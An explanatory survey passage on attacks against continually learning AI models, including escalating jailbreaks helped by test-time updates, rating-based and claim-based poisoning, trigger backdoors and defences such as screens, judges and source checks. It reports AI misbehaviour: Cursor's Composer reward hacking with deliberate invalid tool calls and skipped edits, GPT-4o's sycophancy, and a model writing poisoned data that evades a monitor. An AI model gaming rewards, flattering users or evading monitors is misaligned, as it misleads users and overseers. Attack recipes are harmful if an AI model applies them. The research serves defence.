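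Feng and colleagues used a language model to write 100 attacks of 12 messages each, which begin harmlessly and escalate in small steps to a harmful request. They ran each attack twice. In one run, the service trained on the first 11 messages and then answered the twelfth; in the other, it answered without any updates. The user's messages were the same in both runs, but the model's replies could differ. The table gives success rates for a single greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, and for ten randomly sampled answers.

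| Model | Greedy, updates off | Greedy, updates on | Ten tries, updates off | Ten tries, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates added 13.00 percentage points to the greedy success rate and 22.25 points to the rate over ten tries. All four models are small, so the increase could differ for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

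The reason for escalating gradually comes from extending the formula of Hu and colleagues to a series of updates. If Δφ(t) is the change to the adapter after message t, the log-probability of a harmful answer y to the final request changes by approximately

Σ ⟨Δφ(t), ∇log p(y)⟩

An update adds to this sum if it moves the adapter in a direction that makes y more likely. Messages that closely resemble the final request should have this effect, for the same reason that training on an honest question helps the model answer it, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate any gradients.

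Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the training text. The model still received and answered the attacker's messages, but the service trained on something else. Averaged over the four models, success over ten tries was 66% when the service trained on the attacker's messages and 44% with no updates. It was also about 44% when the service trained on harmless messages about the same topic or on unrelated harmless instructions, and 48% when it trained on harmful messages about a different topic. With the replaced text, individual models differed from their own no-update results by up to 11 points in either direction, some of which may be chance. The attacker's messages were the same in every condition, so the conversation alone can't explain the increase to 66%, which required training text that was both harmful and on the same topic.

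Another test combined conversations and adapters from different runs of Qwen3-8B. The first figure in each cell is for a greedy answer and the second for ten tries.

| Conversation before the final request | Original adapter | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| From the run without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the run with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

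The bottom row shows that the updated adapter weakens the model's safeguards even without a conversation. The middle row shows that updates also act indirectly, by changing the model's earlier replies in ways that make a harmful final answer more likely even with the original adapter.

The trained adapter mostly affects the request from its own session. With no conversation, the success rate with greedy decoding was 8% on that request and averaged 2.1% on the other 99, compared with 1% for the original adapter. The attacker here supplied only questions. Antonelli and colleagues found much broader damage, probably because their examples included the beginnings of compliant answers, which teach a model a way to respond to almost any request.

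Updates did not consistently help two subtler kinds of attack. In one, the attacker asks for a series of analogies and introduces the harmful subject only in the last message. Updates changed this attack's success rate over ten tries by between −16 and +4 points. In the other, the attacker asks seemingly innocent questions about someone connected with the harmful subject. Updates changed its results by at most 2.5 points.

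Updates clearly make one kind of attack stronger, but the 22-point increase shrinks to about five points for an attacker who can also use the analogy attack. On Gemma, the analogy attack succeeded 64% of the time over ten tries with updates off, while the escalating attack succeeded only 43% of the time with updates on. An attacker who used the better of these two methods on each model would have succeeded 62% of the time without updates and 67% with them.

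### Screening messages and checking updates

Feng and colleagues tested a gate that checks each message with a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, and ends the session at the first message the classifier labels unsafe. The gate stopped all 100 escalating attacks before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. This result covers only attacks, and a classifier strict enough to catch them might also interrupt honest users who discuss sensitive subjects.

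The attacker also made no attempt to evade the screen, so the perfect score applies only to an attacker who ignores the defence. Evasion may be difficult, because the replacement test found that the updates helped only when the text was harmful and on topic, which is what a screen is meant to detect. An attacker who makes the messages innocent enough to pass may lose the benefit of the updates, as happened in the two subtler attacks. But neither of those attacks was designed to pass the screen while still moving the adapter in a useful direction, so this kind of evasion remains untested.

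An operator could instead let the session continue and exclude flagged messages from training. This would protect the adapter, but the conversation could still lead the model to comply. With updates off, the escalating attack succeeded on 19% to 69% of requests over ten tries, depending on the model.

The perplexity detector did much worse than the screen. Of the 100 attacks on Qwen3-8B, 73 succeeded, and the detector flagged none of them at the threshold Antonelli and colleagues had set. Feng and colleagues recalibrated it on half the sessions, but it still caught nothing in the other half. The detector looks for a consistent fall in perplexity across many different harmful answers, but this attack mainly affects the answer to one request.

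They also tried scoring each update separately and using the highest score in the session. At the original threshold, this flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 honest conversations. A detector that measures broad damage may still be useful if users can supply examples with answers. If the service learns only from users' questions, a low score is weak evidence that the session is safe.

### Resets and harmless training data

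If each user has a separate adapter, resets confine an attack to one session, but the attack can still succeed before the reset. Antonelli and colleagues tested systems that reset after every answer, and Feng and colleagues tested one that reset after every session. In both studies, the attacker got a harmful answer before the reset.

More frequent resets would also remove the benefit of learning. The service in the conversation experiment trains on each message after answering it, so if it reset the adapter before the next message, the training would never affect an answer.

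Occasionally resetting the adapter mid-session would leave the model's earlier replies in place. In the test that combined conversations and adapters, restoring the original adapter before the final request cut greedy success from 73% to 60%, almost the same as with no updates. Over ten tries, however, success fell only from 85% to 80%, well above the 67% without updates. To undo the attack, the operator would have to clear the conversation as well as reset the adapter.

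Screening the training text for harmful content is another option, but harmless text can also weaken a model's safeguards, as the ordinary instructions did in the experiments by Khattar and colleagues. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on their own output, even when it contained nothing explicitly harmful. It proposes a short round of safety training afterwards to repair the damage.

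By contrast, training on harmless messages left the average success rate unchanged in the replacement test. The difference may arise because training a model to predict users' questions doesn't directly teach it to comply, while rewarding it for following instructions can. If so, a screen would give more protection to a service that trains only on users' messages than to one that trains on the model's answers.

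### Using updates to strengthen a model

An operator can also use updates to defend against attacks. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small detector that checks whether the model has given a harmful answer. When it finds one, the system pairs the attacker's request with a refusal and trains an adapter on the pair. It also trains on ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't start refusing everything.

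This method was tested on three models against an attack that hides harmful instructions in images and had succeeded every time. The success rate fell below 2% overall and to zero in the second half of the test. The model needed fewer than ten detected attacks to learn to refuse the rest. In another test, the detector caught only 40% of successful attacks, but the success rate still fell from 94% to 1%, because the attacks were similar enough that learning from a few protected the model against the others.

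False alarms can teach the model to refuse ordinary requests. In one version of the system, training the adapter also disturbed the detector, and the model refused 20% of ordinary requests. The final version keeps the detector separate from the weights that change, which reduced that figure to 0.2%. An attacker who learned to trigger false alarms might still be able to make the model refuse honest users.

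*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that trains a small separate model to rewrite each prompt before it reaches the main model, whose weights stay fixed. Whenever the main model refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as an attack and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely. AutoDAN, an attack that keeps revising a prompt until it works, succeeded 23% of the time against this defence, compared with 67% against no defence and 40% against a rewriter that didn't keep learning.

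An attacker who sends many versions of the same prompt could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the system splits each new gradient into a part parallel to the recent average gradient and a part perpendicular to it, then multiplies the parallel part by 0.01. For example, if the rewriter has two weights and recent gradients have changed only the first, a new gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0.03, 4). The same method might limit a poisoner who keeps pushing the weights in one direction, but it would be less effective against one who keeps changing direction.

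*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous updates against an attacker that also adapted. A Qwen3-8B model, the defender, had to follow a set of rules while another model sent it messages designed to make it break them, changing its attacks as the defender improved. The defender passed 27.2% of the tests before training and 75.2% after learning from 100 scenarios with the best of three training algorithms. With earlier examples in its prompt instead of weight updates, it passed 24.1%.

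The 75.2% comes from scenarios the model had already trained on. The average on new scenarios was 61.2%, still more than double the starting rate. The system stores conversations and reuses them for several updates, but old ones become less useful for training as the weights change. With one of the other algorithms, performance improved when the system kept conversations for up to 25 updates but collapsed at 50.

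In this experiment, a separate verifier checked each reply against the rules and set the reward. The attacker chose what to say to the model but could not change the verifier's score, so even a successful attack gave the model a correct example of what to avoid. A service that takes its rewards from users lacks that protection.

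## Experiments on models that learn from users' ratings and claims

If a chat service trains its shared model on users' ratings or claims, one person's input can change the answers everyone gets. An attacker can change only the answers in their own conversation if the service discards its updates after each session. Users who submit claims write text that the model trains on, and the operator has to decide which claims to believe, while users who only rate answers seem to have little control over that text because they don't write it.

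### Changing a model with ratings alone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, study an attacker who can send requests and mark the answers as good or bad, but do nothing else. Most of their experiments use a training method called KTO, which compares each rated answer's current probability with its probability before training:

r = log(probability now / probability before)

Training raises r for answers that users liked and lowers it for answers they disliked. If the model occasionally gives a false answer, the attacker can make that answer more common by liking it whenever it appears.

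How well this attack works depends on how often the model already gives the false answer. Suppose the model chooses between a true and a false answer and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can then approve a false answer in a fraction p of attempts. Each approval pushes the model towards that answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because a probability already close to 1 can hardly rise. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and is only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

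The attacker therefore words the request so that both answers are about equally likely. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. In tests, the false answer appeared 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with a Qwen model and 68% with Zephyr, the seven-billion-parameter model used for the main results. The request should also resemble the questions other people will ask, or the change may not carry over to them.

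Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings instead of collecting them from a live service. They trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned. To find the largest effect this kind of training could have, they first wrote the false answers directly into the data. The model then chose false statements about invented things in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated them in 93% of free answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

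With ratings alone, the model went from choosing the false statement 5% of the time to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's request also included the question other users would ask. These questions had only two options, so 51% is about what guessing would produce. The attack had removed the model's preference for the truth without giving it a firm false belief. The general score stayed at around 60%.

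When asked an open question about the invented things, the model went back to its original answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to promote. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If so, ratings are a greater threat to a coding assistant's habits than to a chatbot's knowledge.

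They also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They describe the effect as comparable, but it was only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers, so the stronger results may depend on KTO. All these figures come from a single round of training on a fixed set of ratings, so they don't show whether the effect would build up if the attacker kept rating each new version's answers.

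### Learning what is surprising

A system that learns from users' claims needs a gate, which is a rule for choosing the claims it trains on. Some recent continual learning methods use surprise as the gate. They train on the inputs the model predicts least accurately, because it presumably knows the rest already. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tested this gate and several others on small language models that were updated repeatedly. Claims arrived in groups of 16, and the system trained an adapter on the accepted ones before reading the next group.

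The true claims were facts about 120 invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions, which no model could have learned beforehand. Half the lies were also about invented people, and the other half contradicted real facts that the model had already learned. Lies made up 30% of the stream in the main tests.

Surprise here is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on a claim's answer. The system trained on a claim if its surprise exceeded 1, which corresponds to a typical probability below 37% for each token. A lie about a known fact nearly always exceeds this threshold, because a model that has learned the fact gives the lie a low probability. After training on claims selected by surprise, the model asserted 84% to 93% of all the lies in the stream, depending on the poisoning share, and 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts.

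To test whether selecting claims by surprise made the model believe lies, Metales and Grabenheinrich compared it with selecting the same number of claims at random. About a quarter of the claims the model trained on were lies under both methods, so selecting by surprise did not favour lies in general. But the model came to believe 99.5% of the lies about known facts when claims were selected by surprise, compared with 88.9% when they were selected at random. A gate that measures novelty therefore offers no protection against lies, and is slightly worse than random selection for lies about familiar subjects.

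### Judges and regression tests

Metales and Grabenheinrich tested the obvious remedy, checking whether claims are true, by adding a judge that had to approve each surprising claim. They simulated judges that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. The model learned nearly every lie the judge approved and few others. If 30 of every 100 claims are lies and the judge is right 90% of the time, it approves three lies and 63 truths, so about 4.5% of the approved claims are false. The measured share was 5.3%.

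Real judges made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, was given a trusted source for half of the invented people. It approved about 1% of the lies but rejected almost every true claim that came without a source. The student model learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% when the judge was perfect. Two smaller judges also accepted few lies and no unsourced truths about the invented people. They rejected 60% to 70% of true changes to well-known facts even when they were given the source and told it was correct. A strict judge therefore keeps out most lies but also blocks many of the true updates that the model is meant to learn.

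An operator could also let the model learn and then test it. After each group of claims, the system tested the model on 200 known facts about other subjects and undid the update if the answers had worsened too much. Metales and Grabenheinrich intended this regression test as their main safety check, but it barely filtered out lies. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, lies made up 15.3% of the claims the model learned without the test and 14.7% with it. The test also reduced the share of new facts the model learned from 67% to 40%, because undoing an update discards the true claims in the group along with the false ones.

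The test failed because a lie about one subject barely changes the answers on others. A regression test might still catch an availability attack, such as the sudden collapse in accuracy that Pang and colleagues caused in an image classifier. The test would have to include questions close to a targeted lie's subject to catch that lie. The operator could write such questions for each incoming claim, but Metales and Grabenheinrich didn't test that.

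### Checking claims against the model and against sources

The model's own knowledge can also serve as a check. Metales and Grabenheinrich asked the original model, before any updates, for its own answer to the same question and calculated

gap = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer

The filter held back any claim with a gap of at least 6, meaning that the claim's answer was typically about 400 times less probable, per token, than the model's own. This method needs no judge. On a fresh set of claims, it held back 76% of the lies about known facts, but also 27% of the true new facts. It did not work against lies about invented people, because the model had no beliefs about them to contradict.

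The check also holds back true updates, which is a more serious flaw for a model that is supposed to stay current. When a country elects a new president, the true claim contradicts what the model learned earlier, just as a lie would. In a test with 100 such updates added to the stream, the check held back 77% of lies about known facts and 75% of true updates. Checking claims against the current model instead of the original doesn't solve this. In a pilot, that version held back 46% of true claims because the adapter had become overconfident in what it had recently learned. Checking against the original model avoids that problem, but the original will become more out of date each year.

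An attacker with a copy of the original model can also calculate the gap and submit only lies that pass. About 23% of the lies about known facts passed. With phi4, one of the smaller real judges, 11.5% of the lies selected this way got past both checks, compared with 2.6% of unselected lies.

Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore added a source check. The model could still learn a claim that the gap check had held back if the claim also appeared in a trusted source. The table shows results for a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, with sources for half of the true claims.

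| Gate | Lies about known facts that the model believed | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | 100% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Surprise and judge | 18% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| With the gap check added | 7% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| With the source check added | 9% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

With the source check, the model learned many of the true updates it had missed before, and it learned fewer lies for every truth. When every true claim had a source, it learned 98% of the updates. The check also partly offset the real judges' excessive caution, because a claim with a source didn't need their approval. With phi4 as the judge, the share of updates learned rose from 19% to 47%, and lies fell from 23 to 9 per 1,000 claims learned.

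These results depend on attackers being unable to plant sources. With matching sources planted for 10% of the lies about known facts, lies rose to 35 per 1,000, and with 30% they rose to 65, which was worse than the 41 for the judge alone. For a company assistant that learns from its users, an internal register of regulations might be hard enough to forge, but a public website usually isn't.

These tests used short factual claims, models with at most three billion weights, and no more than about 100 rounds of updating. The attacker didn't adapt to the gates, except in the analysis of selected lies. The results are good evidence about why each gate fails, since the reasons don't depend much on model size, but the exact percentages could be very different in a large commercial system.

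### Harm from data that looks harmless

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that a model trained on harmless-looking falsehoods can not only repeat them but also behave differently on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile aims. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to more than 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

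They attribute this to training the model to say things it doesn't believe. In a second experiment, they implanted false versions of 12 real news events, one at a time. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. Every trained model asserted its false fact, but models that still represented the true fact more strongly became more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96, excluding one exceptional fact. When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the model tended to believe it, and for 11 of the 12 facts it became less misaligned.

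True news might have a similar effect if the model refuses to believe it. The experiment didn't test this, because the model already believed the true facts used for comparison. For the same reason, it's unclear whether the updates learned in the streaming experiment had any harmful effect of this kind. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured what their models believed about facts and did not test for misalignment.

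Screening for harmful content gives little protection against false facts. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and a language model acting as judge flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A method based on the model's internal activity responded to the false facts but didn't identify which version of the data would do more harm. Screens can also fail against deliberate evasion. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model that could practise against a monitor wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

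Both experiments fine-tuned models once on fixed datasets. A screen stopped the escalating conversations in the session-learning experiment, but neither kind of data used here has to contain text that a screen would flag as harmful.

### Does honest data dilute poison?

In the running-average example, honest data dilutes any poison that gets through the gates, but in a language model an honest example can have almost no effect on what the attacker changed. By the inner-product formula, honest data undoes the damage only if its gradient opposes the poison's gradient. If the two gradients are at right angles, even a thousand honest examples may not repair the damage.

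Hillel and colleagues offer this explanation for one of their results. They used ratings to promote false financial news. The model chose the false news in 34% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 73% after it, even though there were only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones.

The largest experiment on dilution concerns pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but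 this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of ordinary instructions in the data from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. The inner-product account would predict this, since ordinary instructions contain neither the trigger nor a harmful request, so training on them should do little to counter the backdoor.

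The share of training data that is poisoned can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. If 250 poisoned examples are enough, a service with a million honest contributions a day is no safer than one with 10,000, and it may be easier to slip 250 examples into the larger one. Spreading the examples out doesn't seem to weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples in total when many were in the same batch, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. So for a continuously updated model, limits on sudden bursts of data would not stop an attacker who submits a few examples at a time.

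The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that these were simple backdoors with low stakes, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Some attacks seem to need a large share of the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models became broadly misaligned only once somewhere between 25% and 75% of a 6,000-example dataset was bad. Because the dataset's size was fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of bad examples mattered, but even 25% is 1,500 examples. The attack also had no trigger, so each correct example contradicted the bad ones. Honest data probably dilutes poison well when it contradicts the poison directly, but does little against poison tied to a trigger that honest users never mention.

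### When honest data makes poison stronger

Adding honest data can even make an attack succeed when it would otherwise fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asked it to name a bird and it gave an obsolete 19th-century bird name. When a user with that name asked general questions, the model answered as if it were living in the 19th century only 8.1% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names got current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for users with the original name but stayed low for others.

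In the poisoned data, the user's name and the request for a bird always appear together, so the model could learn to associate old-fashioned language with either one. If it associates the style with bird questions, it behaves normally in a general conversation. In the clean examples, bird questions without the name have answers in ordinary language, so training on them teaches the model to treat the name as the trigger.

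Clarke and colleagues describe this with a small regression model. The fraction of the attacker's behaviour that appears when an ordinary request contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The match q is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. They assume that c is much larger, because a name is a small part of a request.

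With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% when there are 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L is about 6% even with the 100,000 matching clean examples, so the attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison.

An experiment with the same numbers of examples came close to these figures. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, without any German, for a user with a particular name. Earlier research had shown that such lists can pass a trait to another copy of the same model. Training a copy on these lists alone produced no German answers. With 100,000 ordinary lists added, the copy answered that user in German 72% of the time. This match is weak evidence for the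 formula, because they chose its constants for illustration. But the formula also correctly predicts that unrelated data won't have this effect, since the rate was zero when they replaced all the ordinary lists with general instructions.

Besides odd traits like these, the effect appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits and, more weakly, in a test of misalignment. In that test, examples of cheating on tasks under a particular system prompt led to misaligned answers 6.7% of the time on their own and 15.7% of the time when mixed with clean examples.

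An operator who accepts users' contributions can't reliably check a suspicious batch by training a test copy of the model on that batch alone. The test copy could show no change, and the same batch could then create a backdoor in the real model, where honest contributions in the same format supply the contrast the backdoor depends on. The operator would have to test the batch mixed with honest data, and would still need to guess the trigger to detect the backdoor.

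It's less clear how often this would happen by itself. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, and the German effect disappeared when they used plain gradient descent instead of a method that rescales each weight's step. They also trained on the poisoned and clean examples together. In a continuously updated model, the clean examples may arrive weeks after the poisoned ones, and nobody has tested whether they would still complete the backdoor.

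### Poison across successive rounds of training

Several experiments have tested how honest data that arrives after the poison affects a model. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

However, standard tests can overstate the recovery. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, it gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of standard test questions. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

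An attacker may also poison a model's training data more than once. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the usual sequence in which developers train a model first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. They planted a backdoor in the first stage by poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Training on clean data in the second stage reduced this rate to nearly zero.

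They then also poisoned the second stage, using the same trigger. One version of that stage trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Poisoning up to 5% of the preferences had almost no effect by itself. Combined with the poison in the first stage, it produced a strong backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion weights. Since neither attack worked alone, the clean second stage had apparently not removed all of the first backdoor from the weights.

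The evidence is less striking for DPO, because most of the danger came from the preference data alone. With the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs and none of the first-stage data gave a 92.8% success rate. Poisoning 0.5% of the first-stage data and 1% of the preference pairs raised it to 100%. Both attacks add up to 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the attacks didn't use the same number of poisoned examples.

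Two attackers who used different triggers helped each other little. When a prompt contained both triggers, the model behaved as the later poison had taught it to. The main risk is therefore one persistent attacker, or several who coordinate. Continuous updating helps them because there is always another round of training in which to add poison. An operator who tests the model after each round may see the backdoor disappear and conclude that the model is safe, even though a little more poison could bring the backdoor back.

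When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between the two poisoned ones, the later poison could no longer revive the backdoor from the first. But when the DPO stage was itself poisoned, the backdoor planted there survived into the last stage. Each stage ran only once, with thousands of examples. A service that retrains every few hours uses much smaller rounds, and no one has yet measured how many clean rounds it would need to keep an old backdoor from returning.

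## What has been seen in deployed systems

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. There is much less public evidence of outsiders attacking deployed systems that learn. The table lists three attacks and one accident.

| Case | Reported by | What outsiders supplied | Did the weights change? | Did an attacker calculate a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | Abusive messages | Unknown | No sign of it |
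| Gmail, 2017–18 | Google | False "not spam" reports | Google hasn't said | No sign of it |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | McAfee | Mutated ransomware files | Unknown | No sign of it |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI | Honest ratings | Yes | There was no attacker |

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*. Many of the tweets were racist or sexist, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability.

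Tay has become the standard example of users poisoning a model that learns from them. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Tay used conversations as training data, and users exploited a "repeat after me" command to fill that data with offensive language. Tay then repeated the language to people who hadn't asked for it.

Microsoft published too little to confirm this. In its first statement, reported by Ingram (2016) in Fortune, Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In a later apology, Microsoft's Peter Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported only that many people believed Tay had learned the phrases it repeated.

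Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have simply echoed users, stored their phrases for reuse, or updated its weights. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond favoured the second explanation. He described Tay as recording, slicing and reassembling users' words, and doubted that this should be called "learning". The repair depends on which explanation is right, because Microsoft could have deleted stored phrases, but if the weights had changed it would have had to retrain the model or restore its earlier weights.

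Echoing can't explain all of Tay's offensive replies because some didn't involve the command, according to the online summary *Tay AI Chatbot*. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. That reply could have come from a stored phrase, a changed weight or text that Tay had learned from before its release. The case is therefore weak evidence about attacks on weights, though it is good evidence that a crowd can corrupt a public chatbot in hours just by typing at it.

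### False reports to Gmail

The Gmail case is closer to the attacks in the theory sections. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to confuse the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

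These spammers controlled both the input and the label. In the simple filter from the first section, each false report would lower the weight of every word in the message. The spammer only has to send the message and have an accomplice click a button, without calculating anything.

Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts worked. Gmail combined a large linear classifier with a neural network, a reputation system and other checks, so spammers who shifted one part might still have failed to get their messages delivered. In an older experiment on SpamBayes, a filter without such protection, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. At Gmail's scale, 1% of the training messages would be an enormous number.

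### Mutated malware on a shared platform

Antivirus companies share suspicious files through VirusTotal. According to MITRE's catalogue, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and every file had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that the submitter had used metame, a freely available tool that automatically rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants.

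Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as ransomware. A model trained on these labels might learn to associate ransomware with meaningless features of broken files, and then flag harmless software.

MITRE classifies this as poisoning of the vendors' training data, but its entry includes no before-and-after measurements of any model, does not identify a culprit and lists no references. The motive is also unclear, since someone testing whether rewritten ransomware could evade detection might have uploaded the same files. The case shows that false samples entered a shared source of training data and were labeled incorrectly, but not that they damaged a model.

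Later laboratory work makes the danger more plausible. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added tiny malicious patterns to harmless Android apps, which caused antivirus engines to label the apps as malware. Training on those labels could poison a classifier. The attacker in NIST's malware example had no control over the labels, but this attack controls them indirectly by fooling the antivirus software.

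### A flattering update with no attacker

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is the best documented of the four cases and the only one in which the weights definitely changed. OpenAI released it over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

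OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

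An example shows how honest ratings could have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a balanced answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have half the total weight, the balanced answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Once the ratings have more than about 57% of the weight, training starts to favour the flattering answer. Nobody has to submit a false rating, so a filter for fake accounts wouldn't help.

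OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the model did well in broader tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to please raters should get good ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

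An attacker with enough accounts could deliberately shift the same signal. Hillel and colleagues showed in simulation that ratings alone can promote insecure code. In the GPT-4o case, a major provider used ratings in training and released a model with an unintended change in behaviour. That case doesn't show how many coordinated accounts an attack would need.

### A new model every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a cycle of about five hours for updating its coding model, Composer, from user interactions. Its software first converts users' reactions into rewards. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the new version if it shows no significant regressions.

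Jackson and colleagues report that in a trial with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. They had earlier used the same approach for Tab, another Cursor model.

Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because training penalised failed attempts but not invalid requests. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

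In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. After noticing that the model was making fewer edits, the company changed the reward.

Discarding suspicious data can be less safe than it looks, as the first of these failures shows. If the model can influence what a gate discards, it may learn to produce data the gate will discard to avoid a penalty.

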